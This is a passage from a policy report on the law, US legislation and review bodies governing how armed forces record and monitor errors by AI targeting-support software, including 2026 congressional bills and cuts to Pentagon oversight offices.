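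When an armed force does not explain a strike, people seek answers elsewhere, including through courts and legislatures. In November 2026, Iranian officials announced legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over Minab, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays Iranian state media. Such cases face serious obstacles because states usually have immunity in each other's courts. The US House defence policy bill would give the armed services committee the investigation's final report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days would not start as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

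## What do law and policy require?

No treaty requires an armed force to calculate the error rate of its targeting software. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, regulates attacks and the people who plan them, and its main treaties are older than any system in this report. Any duty to monitor an AI-DSS would therefore have to follow from more general duties. National policies are more specific, but governments can change them at any time. Several bills in the US Congress would turn some of this policy into law, but none had passed by the end of November 2026.

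### Duties that apply to every attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed rules. Article 57 requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

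In the drilling-yard case, the analyst could have seen the true date of the depot entry with one click, so checking it was clearly feasible. Visiting the yard wasn't feasible, because it was behind enemy lines. Her decision must be judged on the information reasonably available to her at the time, so the aid group's report eleven days later doesn't by itself make the attack unlawful.

Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under their command. A software error is not a breach in this sense, nor is a reviewer's honest and reasonable mistake. But a commander who learns that her analysts approve every nomination without looking at it must stop the practice, because it probably violates Article 57.

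States must also investigate suspected war crimes. Most wrong target nominations won't be war crimes, because a war crime generally requires intent or, on some views, recklessness. But without records, a force will find it hard to tell a reckless approval from a reasonable mistake.

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but customary law still binds them. Customary law arises from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

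| Duty | In the Protocol | For states outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care, verifying targets, cancelling mistaken attacks | Article 57 | Custom, though states disagree about some details |
| Commanders preventing and punishing breaches | Article 87 | Custom, at least in its core |
| Investigating suspected war crimes | Follows in part from Articles 85 to 87 | The Geneva Conventions for the gravest breaches, custom for other war crimes |
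| Legal review of new weapons, means and methods | Article 36 | Disputed as custom |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, listed the first three duties as customary law in a 2005 study. The US government objected to the study's method the following year, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions, and it has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. According to the ICRC study, the customary rules on precautions also apply in wars against armed groups, which matters for Gaza and Somalia.

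Israel's Supreme Court set out a more specific duty in its December 2006 ruling on targeted killings. After an attack on a civilian suspected of taking a direct part in hostilities, the state must hold an independent inquiry into how accurately it identified the target. An armed force that followed this rule for every person it attacked would collect much of the ground truth that Lavender's critics want. But the court was considering individual operations, and it is unclear how the rule applies in a war with thousands of strikes.

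### Is an AI-DSS a "means or method of warfare"?

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers software that only advises.

On the narrow view, a means of warfare is a weapon or the equipment that delivers it. An AI-DSS does not qualify under this definition because it destroys nothing and a person decides what to do with its output. If every tool that influenced an attack needed a review, lawyers would also have to examine maps, radios and spreadsheets. The US Department of Defense's general rules are similarly limited, requiring legal reviews of weapons and weapon systems.

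Supporters of a wider reading, including the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, point out that the drafters included other terms besides "weapon". Software that proposes whom to attack can affect civilians more than a new type of bomb does. A bomb that often hits the wrong house would clearly need a review, and they argue that software that often sends an accurate bomb to the wrong house should get one too.

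They have the better argument, because "method" refers to the way a force fights. A force that generates its target list by scoring a whole population, then checks each name for 20 seconds, has arguably adopted a new method, whatever the software is called. Replacing a paper map with a digital one that shows the same buildings hardly changes the method. A sensible test would be whether the software's output helps determine whom or what the force attacks. This would cover software that nominates or ranks targets, but not maps and spreadsheets.

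Even if the wider reading is correct, it achieves less than its supporters might hope. The ICRC's 1987 commentary explains that reviewers assess the normal use they expect at the time of the review. If an army tells them that analysts will spend 15 minutes on each nomination, they needn't consider what happens when analysts spend 20 seconds. The article's four triggers for review all come before regular use or at its start. Supporters of repeated review argue that a major change amounts to adopting something new, but that argument doesn't cover a fault that was there from the beginning. States also don't have to publish their reviews.

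### Does a duty to keep monitoring follow?

Article 57 is a stronger basis for monitoring because it applies again with each attack. Suppose checks show that 10 of 60 nominations in orchards were wrong. A planner who knows this and approves the next orchard target after a glance has not done everything feasible to verify it, but a planner who has never heard of the problem may have. How far Article 57 supports monitoring therefore depends largely on whether the force may leave planners unaware of such problems.

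Armies already keep track of how reliable their human sources are. Intelligence staff in NATO forces grade each source from A to F based on its past record and other signs of reliability, and grade each piece of information separately. An officer who launched strikes relying on an informer whose tips nobody had ever checked would struggle to show that he had verified his targets. Software that nominates hundreds of targets a day seems to need at least as thorough a record of its reliability as an informer does.

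States can reply that Article 57 leaves the choice of precautions to them. One force might verify each target so thoroughly that the software's error rate hardly matters. Another might lack the staff for any follow-up during heavy fighting, which would make monitoring infeasible.

Criminal law doesn't clearly punish commanders for failing to look for problems. In 2001 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander is responsible for his subordinates' crimes if he had information that put him on notice, but that neglecting to acquire such information is not a separate offence. In 2009 judges at the International Criminal Court read that court's statute more strictly, as requiring commanders to take active steps to learn what their troops are doing. Both rulings concern crimes by people, so they apply to software only by analogy. Under the 2001 ruling,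 a cautious commander might prefer not to receive an error report, because it could put him on notice.

Article 57 probably requires some form of monitoring when a force relies on software to choose large numbers of targets, because otherwise nobody can know whether the force's verification works. But no international court appears to have ruled on this, and even a court that agreed would be unlikely to interpret the words "constant care" as requiring a particular sample size or retention period.

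### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The most often cited US rule on military AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials.

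The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them. An AI-DSS such as Maven performs the same functions, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

Whether the directive applies depends on where the software runs. If an armed drone carries an image model that points out a lorry to its operator, the model is part of a semi-autonomous weapon system and the directive applies. If the same model runs on a server at headquarters and marks the same lorry for an analyst, who passes the coordinates to a pilot, the directive probably does not apply, although the risk to the people in the lorry is much the same. Maven is harder to classify because users can go from a marked target to a strike order on one screen, and a lawyer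 could argue that the platform and the weapons it directs form one system.

The directive doesn't require even a semi-autonomous weapon to undergo the senior review that many autonomous weapons need, as long as it has no autonomous mode. An AI-DSS is still subject to the Pentagon's general rules on testing, its 2020 ethical principles for AI and the guidance in its Responsible AI Toolkit. Those principles call for systems that staff can trace, switch off and test throughout their life, but don't specify what a decision record must contain.

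### The 2024 framework and the 2026 strategy

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework for managing its risks. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously for that use and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It also required regular monitoring after deployment for AI uses it classed as high-impact, although officials could grant waivers.

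It is doubtful that the framework still has any practical force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered a review of the measures agencies had taken under it. Neither step in itself repealed the memorandum, which was a separate document. But a president can withdraw or choose not to enforce a predecessor's memorandum, and courts would be unlikely to enforce this one on behalf of a civilian abroad. It can't be counted as a working safeguard without evidence that the Pentagon still applies it.

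The Pentagon's own AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, however, prioritizes speed. It requires the department to put the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of public release and to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. It also sets up a board that can waive internal requirements when they slow AI projects. The strategy describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't fully do what their users intend.

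The 30-day target leaves little time for tests such as the 300 checks in shadow mode, which would take five analysts six weeks. The strategy binds the department's staff until someone replaces it, but it can't override an act of Congress or the law of armed conflict. "Any lawful use" therefore doesn't permit unlawful targeting, but it does prevent a supplier from using its contract to set stricter limits, such as barring its model from proposing human targets.

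### The monitoring clauses in the 2026 bills

Congress could set rules that a defence secretary can't waive. Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and both chambers' versions of the yearly defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, have clauses on it. The table compares what they would require. Its entries for Kelly's bill and the three clauses of the defence bills come from Just Security's comparison of the texts.

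| Proposal | What staff must record | Who receives it | Civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff's bill | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions; separately, incidents and failures | The Pentagon's test director holds the incident repository; Congress gets reports every six months | Named in the reports to Congress |
| Gillibrand's bill | Logs sufficient for oversight, investigation and after-action review | No recipient named for the logs; Congress gets notices and a yearly briefing | Not named |
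| Kelly's bill | Records relating to targeting decisions | None named | A civilian harm office, but no link to AI |
| Senate section 1647 | Failures of autonomous weapons and military AI | An incident repository | Part of the risk categories, not named for the repository |
| House section 1502 | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A Pentagon reporting programme | Not named |
| House section 1524 | Left to a revised Directive 3000.09, which must cover auditability and traceability | Left to the directive | Not named |

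The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, has the most detailed rules. For each attack or class of attacks, the Pentagon would have to name a commander who is legally accountable, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. Records would have to be detailed enough for someone to check afterwards whether the attack complied with the rules. Systems would also have to show operators, in or near real time, how good the data behind an output is. That requirement might have exposed the 19-month-old depot entry.

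Much of this would not apply to decision support. Schiff copied several exclusions from Directive 3000.09, including the one for systems that are not weapon systems, and added another for systems whose only purpose is to identify possible targets. The Pentagon would not have to keep records or name a commander for excluded systems. It would still have to report to Congress on significant operational use of any of its AI, including any incident that killed or injured civilians. The Pentagon could therefore have to explain a strike that followed a Maven nomination without having been required to keep the necessary records.

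Schiff's bill is also weaker on the human check than its title suggests, because tests "may", but need not, examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. Within six months of the act taking effect, the Pentagon would have to review all covered systems already in use and stop using any that it couldn't declare compliant. But the bill also calls for a justification for continuing to use such a system while engineers fix it, which seems to contradict the order to stop.

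Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, explicitly covers decision support. It classes AI that supports lethal targeting, such as by combining intelligence or recommending targets, as "high-consequence". An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to approve each such application in writing. Before signing, the official would have to ensure that the application had logs, rules for keeping them and a way to monitor it continuously after deployment.

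The bill doesn't define what the logs must contain or how long staff must keep them. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because this rule applies to categories, a new language model for target recommendation might not require notice if an older model already did the same job. The section on approvals has no separate rule for systems already in use, such as Maven.

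Another section of Gillibrand's bill would require suppliers of the most advanced models to report incidents. They would have 72 hours to report stolen models or corrupted training data, and seven days to report newly found vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model. These categories mainly concern security. If a model kept labelling schools as military sites, its supplier might have to report this as a risk to the department's operations, but the list does not mention civilian harm, and a supplier without access to classified targeting data would probably never learn of the errors. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) adds that the Pentagon would have 180 days to change its procurement rules, which could give it a legal way to obtain suppliers' logs.

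Senator Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions. It would also make an office for reducing civilian harm a legal requirement, but Just Security points out that this clause isn't connected to the rest of the bill. The office would have no stated role in examining the targeting records.

The Senate defence bill largely follows a different proposal, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Section 1647 of the bill covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Under this section, the Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers by how much human judgement they need, train staff to question and override outputs, and update legal reviews before fielding. Section 1653 adds that force must remain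 subject to a clear and accountable human chain of command.

In the House bill, section 1524 would most directly close the gap in Directive 3000.09 by requiring the Pentagon to extend its policy to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. The clause was section 1513 in the committee's version, as summarised in JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), so a search by number may turn up the wrong text. Its weakness is that the Pentagon would write the rules, so the updated directive could require a full decision record or merely include a sentence about traceability.

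The repositories could miss the cases that matter most for civilians. In the drilling-yard case, the classifier had no better label available, the fusion program calculated correctly and the database was out of date. A unit could truthfully report that no AI had failed, so section 1647's repository might never receive the case. The same could happen with Minab if the error was in a database. Section 1502 may cover more of these cases, because a date that misleads analysts could count as a vulnerability before it causes any harm.

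Just Security criticises the Senate bills for not addressing how to respond when AI contributes to civilian harm, such as by reviewing the strike. The criticism is slightly unfair to Schiff's bill, which would require reports to Congress to account for such incidents and recommend ways to prevent them, but it is correct about the other proposals. A short amendment could fix most of the problem by requiring an entry whenever a strike harmed civilians and an AI output had contributed to the target's nomination, whether or not anyone thinks the software failed.

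### Where the defence bill stands

None of these clauses is law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). A motion to begin debate on that bill failed on 14 July, when it got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 to 212. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats voted against the House version because of the war with Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate bill for the same reason, so the dispute was not about the AI clauses.

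In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. A 28 November column by Huber (2026), *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, also describes the negotiations as continuing. Negotiators can change or drop any clause, so section 1647 may not survive in its present form.

Time is short because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the old Congress ends in early January, and members would have to reintroduce them. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, but adds that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. Delay could therefore lead to stronger rules on AI, though it would also prolong the present gap.

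Last year's defence act, already in force, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. That could give offices a common definition of an error. But a model assessment doesn't show how reviewers use the model's output or what a strike hit, so it would not replace a decision record.

### Britain, NATO and the international declarations

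Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence also issued a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to AI throughout defence, so it covers a targeting tool whether or not the tool counts as a weapon. Senior officers in each major part of the ministry are responsible for its AI, and project teams must manage a system's risks for as long as it is in use. JSP 936 is better designed for monitoring an AI-DSS than Directive 3000.09, but it is internal policy and gives civilians and outside researchers no right to see a system's error rate.

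In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI, including traceability, reliability throughout a system's life, and the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. The principles took on more practical importance in 2025, when NATO bought a version of Maven for its own command. But they don't specify what NATO staff must log or how many errors should lead staff to switch the system off. Each member also remains responsible for its own forces.

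Two wider agreements are weaker still, since they are not legally binding and set up no inspector. In November 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have joined. Under it, states should test systems throughout their life, make them auditable by defence staff and keep the ability to deactivate them. The State Department explained that the declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life.

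The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The second, in Seoul, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for human responsibility, legal reviews and safeguards against malfunctions. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, states considered a text that encouraged them to share information about their national oversight where security allows. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and that the United States and China did not.

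The ICRC's recommendations focus on the user. It says an AI-DSS should support human decisions without hindering or replacing them, and commanders must weigh the information available from all sources instead of relying on the software's output alone. If a force adopted the second recommendation as a rule, it could check compliance by using its logs to count how many approvals rested on a source other than the AI summary.

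### What the EU requires of civilian software

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows that a legislature can write much more exact rules. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. For software that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, the log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If such a system causes a death, its provider must tell the authorities within ten days of learning of it. These duties have not yet taken effect.

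Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Act, a company that uses facial recognition to identify suspects for a civilian client would have to log who checked each match, but an army that used similar software to choose bombing targets would not. The exclusion reflects the EU's limited powers over national security, so it doesn't show that lawmakers consider military errors less serious.

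The Act's list of log fields would suit software that nominates people as targets, but an army would need to keep the logs for longer. The Act requires companies and users to keep them for at least six months, which is too short for strikes such as the one near El Burr, where the footage was still useful after seven years. Suppliers that sell to both civilian and military customers will have to build such logs for their civilian products anyway, so an armed force could ask for the same function in its contract without waiting for a new law.

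## Who should review the records?

A decision record is useful only if its reviewer can recognise an error and do something about it. Four tests help to judge a possible reviewer. Access means being able to see the records, including the secret parts. Competence means knowing the software, the targeting process or the place well enough to interpret them. Independence means that the reviewer's career, budget or sales don't depend on the finding. Power to act means being able to change something, from one database entry to the use of the software across the force.

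No single reviewer passes all four tests. People close to a strike know the most about it, but they may have approved it. Outsiders can criticise freely but see very little of the record. A force therefore needs several reviewers who see different parts of the record, and at least one reviewer with the power to act should have had no part in the strike.

### The targeting cell and its commander

The analysts who use the system have the best access. In the drilling-yard case, they could open every source, knew the district, remembered what they had told each other, and could withdraw a nomination within seconds. Analysts should report every error and near miss they notice, because nobody else will notice most of them in time.

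But they shouldn't be the only judges of their own errors. The analyst who forwarded the lorry would have to decide whether she should have opened the source details. Even if she were honest, she would probably check the depot entry in the same database that had misled her. Her commander also has an interest in the answer, because a long list of errors may count against the unit.

Relying on units' own reports can also make the wrong unit look bad. Suppose one unit makes 10 errors a month and reports 9 of them, while another makes 20 and reports 2. The first unit looks more than four times worse, although it makes half as many errors. If headquarters ranks units by the errors they report, careful units will soon report fewer. Headquarters should instead check a random sample of each unit's decisions and ask questions when a unit reports far fewer errors than the sample suggests.

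A commander can restrict or suspend the software immediately, but only within her own command, and she may have approved the strike under review. Her legal adviser knows the rules but may not know what a score of 90 percent means. He also works for her and may be reviewing his own advice.

This problem can extend to the head of a legal service. Israel's Military Advocate General leads the lawyers who advise the army on attacks and also decides whether to open criminal investigations into those attacks. Since 2014 a standing fact-finding body outside the chain of command has examined unusual incidents, but it passes its findings to the Advocate General.

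Hegseth's Pentagon fired the US military's top lawyers (The Intercept, 2026). Hegseth said he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The firings could make a junior adviser hesitate to advise in writing that a unit stop using its software. Someone outside the command should therefore receive a copy of any such advice.

### Central analysts who know the field

A central technical team can combine the records of every unit that uses the same software, which is the only practical way to find rare faults. The team should be able to order a return to an earlier version of the software and to suspend its use when it crosses limits the force agreed beforehand.

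The monitoring team's independence depends on whom it reports to. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer is responsible for spreading AI through the department, and he told a court how much Grok had helped in the war with Iran. If the team reported to him, any problems it found would reflect badly on his programme. The team would be better placed in the test office, which doesn't have to promote the tools.

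Central analysts also need field knowledge, because logs are easy to misread from a distance. A team that has spent an hour discussing a target aloud may then approve it in 12 seconds, which looks careless in the log. A unit may reject a third of its nominations every September because its analysts know that local farmers carry long irrigation pipes on lorries after the harvest, but a central analyst could think the unit distrusts the software. An analyst who had never heard of celebratory gunfire might have scored the two men in Kirkuk as correctly identified fighters, and the statistics would then have included the error as a success.

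The team should include people who have recently worked in a targeting cell and someone who knows the region and its language. It should ask the analyst who made a decision to explain it before classifying it as an error. Rotating staff between the field and the centre keeps the team's knowledge current, but an officer who expects to return to her old unit may judge it too leniently, so she shouldn't review that unit's cases.

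Suitable reviewers may be scarce. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) noted that most combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field, had not recently carried out strikes. Their staff had less experience of civilian harm, and they had to write much of their own guidance and training.

### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of American weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. Its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so the office is more independent than a project's own testers.

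In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts. According to his memo, quoted in Military Times (2025), an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems to the troops. He promised in the memo that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. In a letter that Sen. Warren's office (2026) published in August, members of the armed services committees asked what analysis supported that figure and wrote that the department had provided no justification for the cuts as of May 2026.

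Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these numbers:

| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | Not given |

In their letter, the lawmakers describe a cut from 126 posts to 30, but the posts GAO lists for May 2025 add up to 89. By January 2026 the office had recovered about a quarter of the posts it had lost. If the list still had 173 programmes then, each post covered nearly four, compared with about three before the cuts. The staff cuts don't fully explain why the list got shorter, because several factors contributed.

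Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that former officials said the staff cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The armed services still run their own tests, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

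Hegseth's reorganisation also abolished the office's senior executive deputy director positions. The letter quotes GAO as saying that these deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. That standing matters when a tester has to tell a general that software he wants isn't ready. The public has also lost access to the office's unclassified annual reports, all of which had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026.

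For an AI-DSS, the test office could run exercises with planted errors and check each major update on a sample of live records. Schiff's bill would also give the office's director the repository of AI incidents. With 45 civilian posts, the office would probably have to neglect other programmes or hire more people to do this.

### Civilian protection staff

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up under a 2022 law, trains staff and studies how to reduce civilian harm. Other specialists worked inside the commands. The radio report *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how these specialists review a target, such as by watching who goes in and out of a building to find out whether it is a headquarters or a school. They are well suited to finding errors caused by an old database entry rather than a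 bad image model.

The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine at the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Two defence officials confirmed that the number was still nine in July 2026. Bowman reports that staffing across the whole programme fell from more than 150 people to about two dozen.

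US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten specialists to one, according to its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, but a ProPublica reporter said it had lost all ten. If each claim took 20 hours to assess, one person could handle about 90 a year. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, though some will have been Israeli strikes. Cooper told a House committee in May that his command knew of a few dozen allegations and that only one matched a US strike.

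The remaining staff also lack access. Officials told The Intercept that the Center may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. One said the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the 2025 strikes in Yemen.

Stars and Stripes (2025) reported when the cuts began that the administration said it wanted to let commanders concentrate on "lethality". Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict soldiers too much. But ProPublica reported that top commanders all objected to cuts when the Pentagon polled them on three ways to cut or close the programme.

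In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be much use in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be very different. He may be right about examining each target at length, but a random sample works at any scale because its precision depends mainly on how many cases the team checks. Checking 500 randomly chosen strikes would estimate the error rate about as precisely for 50,000 strikes as for 5,000.

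The programme may partly recover. By 31 August 2026 officials had drafted a plan for about 70 staff, but Hegseth had not signed it. Closing the Center altogether would require a change in the law.

Meanwhile, the Center has helped develop an AI tool in Maven that gives commands more information about the civilians around a target, which one official called a "better layer of protection". It also built a prototype AI assistant that reportedly cut the time for producing civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise.

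This clearly appeals to a team of nine because it could let them check targets that nobody would otherwise check. But the 97 percent figure measures speed, so the accuracy of the assessments needs a separate test. Using Maven to check targets that came from Maven also risks relying on the same outdated data twice, so staff should check some of Maven's answers against evidence from outside the platform.

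### What the inspector general found

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General can examine any part of the department and reports to both the secretary and Congress. Its May 2026 review covers the department's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which had 11 objectives, 133 actions and a September 2025 deadline. The plan was meant to provide much of what is needed to find out whether AI-assisted strikes go wrong, including trained staff, common procedures and a shared database of harm, although the review itself doesn't examine AI.

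By February 2025 the department had hired specialists, opened the Center and issued its instruction on civilian harm, but it had not fully completed any of its objectives by the deadline. The main text of the review lists seven as mostly complete and four as partly complete, while an appendix lists six and five.

Progress reversed in February 2025, when the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed closing or shrinking the Center. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but many offices acted as if he had. Specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for the data platform. The steering committee of senior officials met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024 but had not met again by September 2025. An official at one command said the command didn't want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly.

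The platform would have stored harm reports from all commands in one format, and the Center was supposed to use it for three of its nine legal purposes. According to the main text, it was on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but according to the appendix, it was still unusable in tests. Restoring the money might therefore not be enough to produce a working database.

Some of the problems began before the cuts. The steering committee took two years to assign responsibility for each action, and some assignments were still as vague as "combatant commands". The committee relied on offices to report their own progress, and a policy official called the resulting data incomplete and inaccurate.

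The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, had also not set standard confidence levels for identifying a target. It replied that the plan had never required this. Commanders have no common standard for judging whether an AI-DSS score of 90 percent is high enough to approve a strike.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered that the department was complying with the law because it had named a responsible official and the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan. The inspector general disagreed, because the law also requires that official to oversee a detailed policy and gives the Center specific tasks. The inspector general is right that naming an official doesn't complete the tasks. But both of the review's recommendations were unresolved when it came out, because an inspector general can recommend changes but not order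 them.

The inspectors also had trouble with access. Officials refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. Targeting records could be even harder to obtain, because the defence secretary can legally stop an audit that requires sensitive operational plans or intelligence. The inspector general must then notify Congress.

There are also doubts about the review's independence. Just Security notes that it came after the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general, and that his successor's past ties to the administration have raised concerns. The Intercept (2026) reports that Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the Center until the department pushed him out, called the review a "whitewash". That seems too harsh, because the review warns that the department may not be complying with its own legally required policy.

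In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of the targeting cycle at US Southern Command, which covers Latin America. If the inspectors asked for a sample of decision records, they could find out whether the records exist and whether an outsider can follow them.

### Congress and the courts

Congress has more power than any other reviewer outside the armed forces, because it can demand documents, withhold money and change the law. It is independent of the Pentagon but not of party politics. Military Times reports that in March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target. A letter from the minority has no legal force, but after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, their committees could seek the same information by subpoena.

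Few members of Congress have staff with both the security clearance and the technical training to read a targeting log. Members could ask GAO to review the records for them. GAO completed its audit of the test office in about six months, and it could examine a random sample of decision records in the same way.

Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, address what Congress should ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The wording of such questions matters a great deal. If a senator asks whether a human approves every strike, the official can truthfully answer yes, and nobody has learned anything about the quality of the review. Questions that call for a number or a document are harder to evade. A committee could ask:

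- In how many strikes last year did an AI output contribute to the nomination, and in how many of those did someone later establish what the target was?
- What share of planted errors did reviewers catch in the latest exercise, and how long did they have for each nomination?
- Who can suspend the software, at what error rate, and when did someone last do so?
- Who outside the unit has read any of its decision records in the past six months?
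- Can government staff export and interpret the logs without the supplier's help?

"We don't collect that" would be a useful answer to any of these, because it would tell the committee what to require next.

American courts have mostly declined to judge strikes abroad. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, and its owners sued. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2010 because it held that the decision to attack was a political question. Courts have been more useful to people seeking records. Khan went to court to get the 1,300 assessments that she and Hathaway later analysed. Judges are independent and can order disclosure, but they act only when someone brings a case, and usually years after the strike.

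### What suppliers can see

A supplier knows its software better than any inspector does. It can tell whether an update changed a threshold or another customer has reported the same fault. But it may not see how the military uses its product on secret networks, and it has a commercial interest in what the review finds. Palantir's reply that there was no evidence of a fault in its software at Minab may be correct, but the company would have had reason to give the same reply if it weren't.

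A supplier may have little control over how the military uses its model, because the customer can refuse the limits it proposes and go elsewhere. Just Security summarises an example from February 2026. That month, The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic objected because the Pentagon had rejected safeguards it wanted in its contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. The dispute doesn't show how much either company can see of what soldiers do with its model.

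It suggests two problems for monitoring. Other suppliers may become more reluctant to raise concerns about how the military uses their products. And when a supplier leaves, investigators may lose access to old versions of its model, so their right to use those versions should outlast the contract.

Terrill describes Maven as government-owned, but neither that description nor press accounts establish who may open its logs, or whether government staff can export and interpret them without Palantir's engineers. The contract should give the government the logs in a documented format and list everyone who may read them.

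The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. GAO found that when work on the institute's support contract stopped in 2025, staff at the Pentagon's test office had trouble getting test data for about two months. A similar disruption after a harmful strike could leave investigators without logs in the weeks when they need them most.

Suppliers should give evidence and fix faults, but they should not judge their own systems. In the drilling-yard case, the military could tell the supplier that its classifier has no category for drilling rigs and send it photographs of rigs from a civilian catalogue. The supplier could then fix the fault without learning where the strike took place. If engineers need to see the real data, some of them can get clearances and work on government premises. The government's own technical team should decide whether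 the repair works.

### Secrecy and outside access

Aid groups and journalists often have evidence that the military lacks, because they speak to witnesses and know local sources. They are independent of the armed forces but have no power over them, and sometimes they have nobody to send their evidence to. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to submit reports of civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that it had no procedure for them. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon referred Airwars to the Center, which had a staff of nine.

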